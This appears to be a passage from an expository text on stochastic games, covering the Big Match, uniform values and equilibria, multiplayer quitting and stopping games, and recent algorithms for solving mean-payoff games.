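If x is exactly 0, the last two players have many equilibria, and the resulting payoffs to players 1 and 2 form a bent line from (a₁, 2a₂) through (a₁, a₂/2) to (2a₁, a₂). Unless a₁ and a₂ are both 1, x = 0 has probability zero, and players 1 and 2 expect 1.5a₁ and 1.5a₂, so both want to choose a high number. But if both choose 1, x is certain to be 0, and their payoffs must lie on the bent line, which does not include (1.5, 1.5).

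Suppose player 1 chooses 1. Player 2 can get almost 1.5 by choosing a number just below 1, but there is no largest such number. Player 2 therefore has a best choice only if choosing 1 gives at least 1.5, and at every point on the bent line where player 2 gets that much, player 1 gets only 1. But player 1 could get almost 1.5 by choosing slightly less than 1, and so has no best choice either. The game therefore has no subgame-perfect equilibrium, even with randomisation.

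He and Sun restore a stationary equilibrium by adding noise. They widen the range of x by a small ε at each end and make the last two players indifferent when x is between −ε and ε. These players can then choose one end of the bent line when x is negative and the other when it is positive, so two choices of 1 give (1.5, 1.5) on average.

This does not contradict Mertens and Parthasarathy's theorem, because the transitions in the original game are not continuous in the sense the theorem requires. As a₁ and a₂ approach 1, the range of x shrinks towards 0, but the probability that x is exactly 0 stays at zero until the limit, where it jumps to one.

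Harris, Reny and Robson proved that the games they studied, in which payoffs and chance moves vary continuously, have subgame-perfect equilibria if the players see a public random signal at every stage. Barelli and Duggan (2021) show in *Subgame-perfect equilibrium in games with almost perfect information* that the signal is unnecessary if each individual outcome of the game's own chance moves has probability zero. Every equilibrium payoff with the signal is then also an equilibrium payoff without it.

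## The Big Match: what happens without discounting

In Levy's games, the obstacle to a stationary equilibrium is the continuum of states. Without discounting, stationary strategies can fail even when the players have decisions to make in only one state. The standard example is the Big Match, which Dean Gillette introduced in 1957.

Every day player 2 writes down 0 or 1, and player 1 guesses which. Player 1 gets 1 for a right guess and 0 for a wrong one, and player 2 wants player 1 to get as little as possible. If player 1 guesses 0, they play again the next day. The first time player 1 guesses 1, that day's payoff repeats forever:

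| | Player 2 writes 0 | Player 2 writes 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 guesses 0 | 1 today, play continues | 0 today, play continues |
| Player 1 guesses 1 | 0 forever | 1 forever |

Guessing 1 freezes the payoff, so player 1 has to decide when to take that risk.

### The value with discounting

Suppose first that the players discount, and let λ = 1−δ be the weight of today's payoff in the average. If the game is worth v to player 1, the auxiliary one-shot game is:

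| | Player 2 writes 0 | Player 2 writes 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 guesses 0 | λ + (1−λ)v | (1−λ)v |
| Player 1 guesses 1 | 0 | 1 |

Let x be the probability that player 1 freezes. Player 1 does equally well against 0 and 1 if

(1−x)(λ + (1−λ)v) = (1−x)(1−λ)v + x, so x = λ/(1+λ).

Setting either side equal to v gives v = 1/2, whatever the discount factor. Player 2 can hold player 1 to 1/2 by tossing a fair coin every day.

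Player 1's best strategy does depend on the discount factor. The daily chance of freezing is 1/11 when δ = 0.9 and 1/101 when δ = 0.99. It approaches 0 as δ approaches 1, so in the limit player 1 never freezes. The value is 1/2 for every δ below 1, but the limiting strategy guarantees player 1 only 0, because player 2 can write 1 every day.

### Why a fixed chance of freezing guarantees nothing

Now suppose the players care only about the long-run average payoff, which violates continuity at infinity. If player 1 never freezes, player 2 writes 1 every day. If player 1 freezes with any fixed positive probability, player 2 writes 0 every day, and player 1 eventually freezes a wrong guess. Every stationary strategy therefore guarantees player 1 only 0.

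Letting the chance of freezing vary with the date does not help player 1. The probabilities that player 1 first freezes on day 1, day 2 and so on add up to at most 1, so after some day the remaining ones add up to less than 0.01. Player 2 can write 0 through that day and 1 afterwards. Player 1 then gets a positive long-run average only by freezing after the switch, so the expected average is less than 0.01.

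### Freezing according to the record

In 1968 David Blackwell and Thomas Ferguson showed that player 1 can secure almost 1/2 by keeping a record of what player 2 has written. Player 1 picks a whole number N and keeps the score

m = N + (number of 0s so far) − (number of 1s so far).

Each day, player 1 freezes with probability 1/(m+1)². While the game continues, player 1 has always guessed 0, so every 0 was a right guess and every 1 a wrong one. When N = 9, the chance of freezing depends on the record as follows:

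| 0s minus 1s so far | +10 | +1 | 0 | −1 | −5 | −8 | −9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of freezing | 1/400 | 1/121 | 1/100 | 1/81 | 1/25 | 1/4 | 1 |

To see why this works, let g(m) = m/(2(m+1)), which is always below 1/2. Suppose that tomorrow's score will be worth g to player 1. For any score m of at least 1, today is then worth

if player 2 writes 0: (1 − 1/(m+1)²) × g(m+1) = g(m)

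if player 2 writes 1: 1/(m+1)² + (1 − 1/(m+1)²) × g(m−1) = g(m).

Player 2's choice makes no difference. Since g is below 1/2, it follows that after any number of days

(probability of having frozen a right guess) + ½ × (probability of not having frozen) ≥ g(N).

Player 1 freezes for certain if the score reaches 0, so if player 1 never freezes, the score never reaches 0. The 1s therefore never outnumber the 0s by N, and player 1's long-run average is at least 1/2. So player 1 secures N/(2(N+1)) overall, which is 0.45 when N = 9 and 0.495 when N = 99.

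When N = 9, if player 2 always writes 1, player 1 freezes a right guess within ten days and collects 1 every day after that. If player 2 always writes 0, player 1 freezes a wrong guess with total probability 1/10 and otherwise collects 1 every day, for an average of 0.9. Writing 0 for a thousand days and then switching to 1 also gives player 1 about 0.9. One of player 2's best replies is to alternate, starting with 0, which gives player 1 exactly 0.45. Player 2 gains from a freeze only by writing 0, but every 0 improves player 1's record and makes a freeze less likely.

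The record does not affect future payoffs, so this strategy violates Maskin and Tirole's principle that bygones are bygones, even though it involves no reward or punishment. The record determines how patiently player 1 plays. A freezing chance of 1/(m+1)² equals the optimal chance λ/(1+λ) when λ = 1/(m(m+2)), so player 1 plays as if δ were about 0.99 with a score of 9 and about 0.96 with a score of 4.

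### One strategy for every long game

Jean-François Mertens and Abraham Neyman extended this idea in 1981 to every zero-sum stochastic game with finitely many states and actions. Each player follows optimal strategies for discounted games, adjusting the discount factor according to the payoffs received so far. They proved that every such game has a *uniform value*, a number v such that, for every ε > 0, each player has a single strategy that secures v to within ε in every long enough finite game and at every discount factor close enough to 1.

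The players therefore do not need to know exactly how long the game will last or how patient they are. Stationary strategies in the Big Match lack this advantage. If player 1 uses the best freezing chance for a weight λ₀ on today, but the true weight is λ, player 2 can hold player 1 to

min(λ, λ₀)/(λ + λ₀).

A player who prepares for δ = 0.9 when the true δ is 0.99 can count on only 1/11, or about 0.09.

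*Robust Optimization in Stochastic Games* applies the same theory to players who know their time preferences only roughly. It treats two preferences as close if they give similar weight to each period, so all very patient preferences are close to one another. In finite zero-sum games, a player always has one strategy that is nearly optimal for all preferences in a small enough neighbourhood. For a single known preference, a strategy based on the state and the date is enough, but a strategy for a neighbourhood may have to depend on past play. If play so far has gone well under some of the possible preferences, the player can use later play to improve the result under the others.

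### Two players with mixed interests

When the game is not zero-sum, the corresponding concept is a *uniform equilibrium payoff*. Solan and Vieille (2025), in *Undiscounted Equilibrium in Positive Recursive Absorbing Games with Non-Rectangular Absorption Structure*, define it as a list z of payoffs, one per player, such that for every ε > 0, a single strategy profile is an ε-equilibrium of every sufficiently long finite game and gives payoffs within ε of z in each. In 2000 Nicolas Vieille proved that every two-player stochastic game with finitely many states and actions has such a payoff.

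In a zero-sum game, the discounted value converges to the uniform value as δ approaches 1. But in 1984 Sylvain Sorin gave an example of a game that is not zero-sum in which no limit of discounted equilibrium payoffs is a uniform equilibrium payoff.

The set of discounted equilibrium payoffs may not even converge as δ tends to 1. Renault and Ziliotto (2018), in *Hidden Stochastic Games and Limit Equilibrium Payoffs*, give an example in which it does not, but they prove that the set of payoffs from stationary equilibria always converges. With finitely many states and actions, a finite list of polynomial equations and inequalities describes the stationary equilibria. The solutions can change form only finitely many times as δ approaches 1, so their payoffs converge. Equilibria that depend on the history have no such finite description.

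In their example, player 1 either stops, which gives payoffs of (1/2, 0) forever, or lets player 2 decide. Player 2 can then stop, which gives (0, 1/2) forever, or move the game to a final state. There, each player chooses "stay" or "switch". If both stay, they get (1, 0) for that period and choose again. If both switch, they get (0, 1) forever. If they choose differently, each gets −1 forever.

Each player agrees to enter the final state only if it is worth at least 1/2 on average. Their payoffs there never sum to more than 1, so each must get exactly 1/2. They must therefore both stay for exactly N periods and then both switch, where δ^N = 1/2. If δ is about 0.794, N = 3 works. If δ = 0.9, player 1 has collected 0.469 after six periods and 0.522 after seven, so no N works, and the only equilibrium payoff is (1/2, 0). The players cannot reach exactly 1/2 each by randomising independently,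 because they might then choose differently.

When a suitable N exists, the equilibrium payoffs include every point on the segment from (1/2, 0) to (1/2, 1/2). Suitable discount factors occur arbitrarily close to 1, with unsuitable ones in between, so the set of equilibrium payoffs keeps growing and shrinking as δ rises. The only stationary equilibrium payoff is (1/2, 0) for all these discount factors.

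This example depends on exact timing, and a random signal that the players see after entering the final state would remove the difficulty. In Renault and Ziliotto's other main example, which is more robust, the players see each other's actions and know their current payoffs, but receive only imperfect public signals about the state. Both players' equilibrium payoffs lie between 0.25 and 0.35 at some discount factors arbitrarily close to 1, and between 0.65 and 0.75 at others. No choice of equilibria makes the payoffs converge as the discount factor approaches 1, and the game has no uniform equilibrium payoff. Vieille's theorem does not apply because it assumes that players see the state.

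### Three or more players

Nobody knows whether every stochastic game with finitely many states, actions and players has a uniform equilibrium payoff. *Robust Optimization in Stochastic Games* called this a foundational open problem in July 2026, and the partial results published since then have not settled it.

Much of the work concerns absorbing games, which have a single state that play can leave. Once play leaves it, the payoffs never change again. The Big Match is an absorbing game. In a *quitting game*, a special kind of absorbing game, each player can only continue or quit, and the first day on which anyone quits fixes the payoffs. Flesch, Thuijsman and Vrieze's three-player game with only cyclic equilibria is of this kind. Its payoffs are:

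| Who quits | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Player 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Player 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Players 1 and 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Players 2 and 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Players 1 and 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| All three, or nobody ever | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In one equilibrium, the players take turns, and each quits with probability 1/2 on their own day. On player 1's day, the expected payoffs are 1, 2 and 1. Player 1 gets 1 by quitting. Continuing also has an expected payoff of 1. After continuing, player 1 gets 0 if player 2 quits the next day, or 3 if player 3 quits the day after.

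Eilon Solan proved in 1999 that every three-player absorbing game has a uniform equilibrium payoff. In December 2025, Solan and Vieille settled another class of games, with any number of players, in which everyone gets 0 until play ends and a positive payoff afterwards.

Their other condition concerns the combinations of actions that keep the game going. Two such combinations are linked if they differ in only one player's action, and these links divide the combinations into connected groups. A group is *rectangular* if it contains every combination of the actions that appear in it. For example, suppose two players each have a "safe" and a "risky" action, and the game can end only if both take the risky one. The other three combinations form an L shape, so the group is not rectangular. In a non-rectangular group, there is always a situation where players can end the game by changing their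 actions together, although none could do so alone. Solan and Vieille prove that a uniform equilibrium payoff exists if no group is rectangular.

Their proof cuts the endless game into finite blocks. Given a list w of promised payoffs, they construct an ε-equilibrium of a finite game in which the players receive w if nobody has ended the game by the last stage. They then join the blocks so that the payoffs promised at the end of each block are approximately the payoffs of the next. The players punish anyone who deviates.

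The theorem does not cover quitting games, because only one combination of actions keeps a quitting game going, and a single combination counts as a rectangle. In *Multiplayer Stopping Games with a Conditionally Atomless Filtration* (November 2026), Simon, Solan and Tomkowicz study stopping games, which are like quitting games except that payoffs may also depend on the date and on random events that everyone observes. They prove that every three-player stopping game has an ε-equilibrium for every ε > 0, as long as its payoffs satisfy a mild bound.

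They prove the same for any number of players if the players keep observing enough new randomness, such as a fair coin toss every day. The players can use this randomness to coordinate, much as players use noise in games with a continuum of states. A quitting game provides no such randomness, and Simon and colleagues do not know whether their three-player result extends to four players without it. In continuous time, even a three-player stopping game may have no approximate equilibrium.

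### When the players take turns

Stationary strategies do work without discounting in some zero-sum games. Hoffman and Karp proved in 1966 that both players have optimal stationary strategies if the game is irreducible, meaning play can always get from any state to any other. The Big Match is not irreducible, since a freeze is permanent.

Liggett and Lippman proved the same in 1969 for zero-sum games in which the players take turns and see everything, even if some moves are irreversible. The simplest are *mean-payoff games*, in which chance plays no part. Dorfman and Zwick (2026), in *Strategy recovery for Mean-Payoff Games is as hard as solving them*, describe them as walks through a network. The owner of the current position chooses the next link, every link has a payoff, and one player wants a high long-run average while the other wants a low one. For example:

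| Decision | Payoff | Next position |
|---|---|---|
| The maximiser, at A, stays | 1 | A |
| The maximiser, at A, moves | 0 | B |
| The minimiser, at B, stays | 3 | B |
| The minimiser, at B, returns | 4 | A |

The maximiser should always move and the minimiser should always return, which gives an average of 2. With discounting, the same two strategies are optimal at every δ above 1/3.

Every finite zero-sum game in which players take turns likewise has a pair of stationary strategies that is optimal at every δ close enough to 1, and also for the long-run average. Players who take turns don't need to randomise, so there are only finitely many stationary strategies to consider. The payoff from each pair is a ratio of polynomials in δ, so the comparisons between pairs can change only finitely often as δ approaches 1. In the Big Match, by contrast, the optimal chance of freezing is different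 for every δ, and its limit is no use for the long-run average.

Although the strategies are simple, the values alone are not enough to identify the optimal ones. In a discounted game, a player who knows the values can find the best action from the auxiliary one-shot game. This does not work in the undiscounted example, because A and B both have a long-run value of 2 and a single day's payoff does not affect the average. Staying at A for one day does not lower the maximiser's average, but staying forever gives only 1. Ann had the same problem, since she could always stop tomorrow. Dorfman and Zwick prove that finding optimal strategies from the values is essentially as hard as solving the game from scratch.

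### How fast can a computer solve these games?

If the maximiser can secure an average of at least 2, an optimal stationary strategy gives a short proof. Once we fix that strategy, the minimiser faces a one-player problem, which is easy to solve. A strategy for the minimiser proves the opposite claim in the same way. The problem is therefore in both NP and co-NP, but for decades no one could find a polynomial-time algorithm.

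Repeated updating, as in Shapley's method, can be very slow. Writing δ = 1 − 2⁻⁵⁰ takes only about 50 binary digits, but the standard bound on the number of updates is more than 10¹⁵. Some older methods were fast only when the payoffs were small whole numbers. Others used randomisation and were subexponential, which is faster than exponential but still much slower than polynomial. *Improved subexponential analysis of the Random-Action-Removal algorithm* (Zwick, 2026) tightened the running-time bound for one of these in July. Feodorov and Haslebacher then found the first deterministic subexponential algorithm, and *A Decomposition Theorem and a Simple Algorithm for Contraction Fixed Points* (Chen, Li and Yannakakis, 2026) simplified part of it.

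In October 2026, OpenAI released deterministic algorithms that one of its unreleased models had produced. *OpenAI Math* (2026), a catalogue of the release, lists quasipolynomial algorithms for mean-payoff games with and without chance moves. A polynomial algorithm takes about L^c steps on an input of length L, where c is fixed, while in a quasipolynomial algorithm the exponent can grow with L, but no faster than a power of log L.

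Soleymani and Farina (2026) found such an algorithm by a different method in the same month, in *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for $\ell_\infty$ Contractions*, so the bound does not depend on OpenAI's proofs alone. They use only the fact that Shapley's operator is a contraction. Their algorithm keeps a lower and an upper limit for the value of every state. In each round, it raises the lower limit or lowers the upper limit for each state, which shortens the range between them by an eighth. After 52 rounds, each range is less than a thousandth of its original length, however close δ is to 1.

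The difficult part is deciding which limit is safe to move. The algorithm divides the states into two groups and solves a smaller problem for each group, fixing the other states' values at the middle of their ranges. The answers are reliable only for values extremely close to a limit, so the algorithm repeats the procedure for many slightly different ranges and combines the answers by a weighted vote, a technique from machine learning called boosting.

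In November, *A Polynomial Algorithm for Stochastic Mean-Payoff Games* (Lu, Xiao and Fang, 2026) gave a polynomial-time algorithm for games with any fixed number k of positions where chance chooses the next link. The case k = 0 settles the old question of whether mean-payoff games can be solved in polynomial time. The algorithm takes N^O(2^k) steps, where N is the size of the network, so the number of steps grows very quickly with k.

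Lu and colleagues start with discounted games without chance. They keep one strategy for each player and calculate what each strategy guarantees. The true values lie between these guarantees, and every round of the calculation at least halves the largest gap. They prove that the gap must reach zero after polynomially many rounds, whatever the discount factor δ. To find the strategies for long-run averages, they calculate a δ so close to 1 that raising it further doesn't change the optimal strategies. Part of the method comes from OpenAI's November proof about linear programming.

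One of the lemmas by Lu and colleagues gives a polynomial-time method for finding approximate fixed points of any map that never increases the largest difference between corresponding entries of two lists. Soleymani and Farina had pointed out that such a method would solve turn-based zero-sum games with any number of chance moves. Together, the two results imply that all these games can be solved in polynomial time, although Lu and colleagues state their theorem only for a fixed k.

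Earlier work had suggested that hard cases are rare. Strategy iteration, which repeatedly improves a player's current strategy, is fast in practice. *Algorithms with Smoothed Polynomial-Time Complexity for Deterministic Discounted-sum and Mean-payoff Games* (2026) shows that a variant of it takes polynomial time on average if small random errors affect the payoffs.

### Taking turns is not enough

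If the players' interests are not directly opposed, a turn-based game with finitely many states may have no stationary equilibrium. Hansen and Raskin (2019), in *A Stay-in-a-Set Game without a Stationary Equilibrium*, give an example with two players who take turns to continue or try to quit. Each wants only to avoid losing:

| Decision | Result |
|---|---|
| Player 1 quits | Both win with probability 1/2, both lose with probability 1/4, otherwise play passes to player 2 |
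| Player 2 quits | Both win with probability 1/4, both lose with probability 1/2, otherwise play passes to player 1 |
| Player 1 continues | Play passes to player 2 |
| Player 2 continues | Player 2 loses with probability 1/4, and play passes to player 1 in any case |

If play never ends, player 1 wins, and player 2 almost surely loses.

Suppose there is a stationary equilibrium. If player 2 never quits, player 1 can win for certain by never quitting either. But then player 2 is sure to lose, and would do better to quit. So player 2 must quit with positive probability, and play is sure to end. Player 1 wins with probability 2/3 if player 1's attempt ends the game, but only 1/3 if player 2's does, so player 1 always tries to quit. Against this strategy, player 2 wins with probability 6/13 by always continuing and only 6/15 by always quitting, so player 2 should never quit, which contradicts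 the earlier conclusion that player 2 must quit with positive probability.

The argument depends on a jump in player 1's payoff. If player 2 never quits, player 1 wins for certain by never quitting, but quitting with any positive probability, however small, lowers the chance of winning to 2/3. The existence theorem for discounted games does not apply here because it relies on discounted payoffs having no such jumps.

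An equilibrium exists if the players can remember one bit, which records whether player 2 has lost. As long as player 2 has not lost, player 1 quits with probability 4/7 and player 2 with probability 1/4. Once player 2 has lost, both continue forever. Player 2 then has nothing left to gain or lose, so is willing to let player 1 win. From the start, player 1 wins with probability 2/3 and player 2 with probability 1/2.

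Stationary strategies can also come arbitrarily close to equilibrium. If player 1 always quits and player 2 quits with a tiny probability ε, player 1 has no better reply, and player 2 can gain only slightly by never quitting. In the Big Match, by contrast, no stationary strategy guarantees player 1 more than 0, although nonstationary strategies can guarantee almost 1/2.
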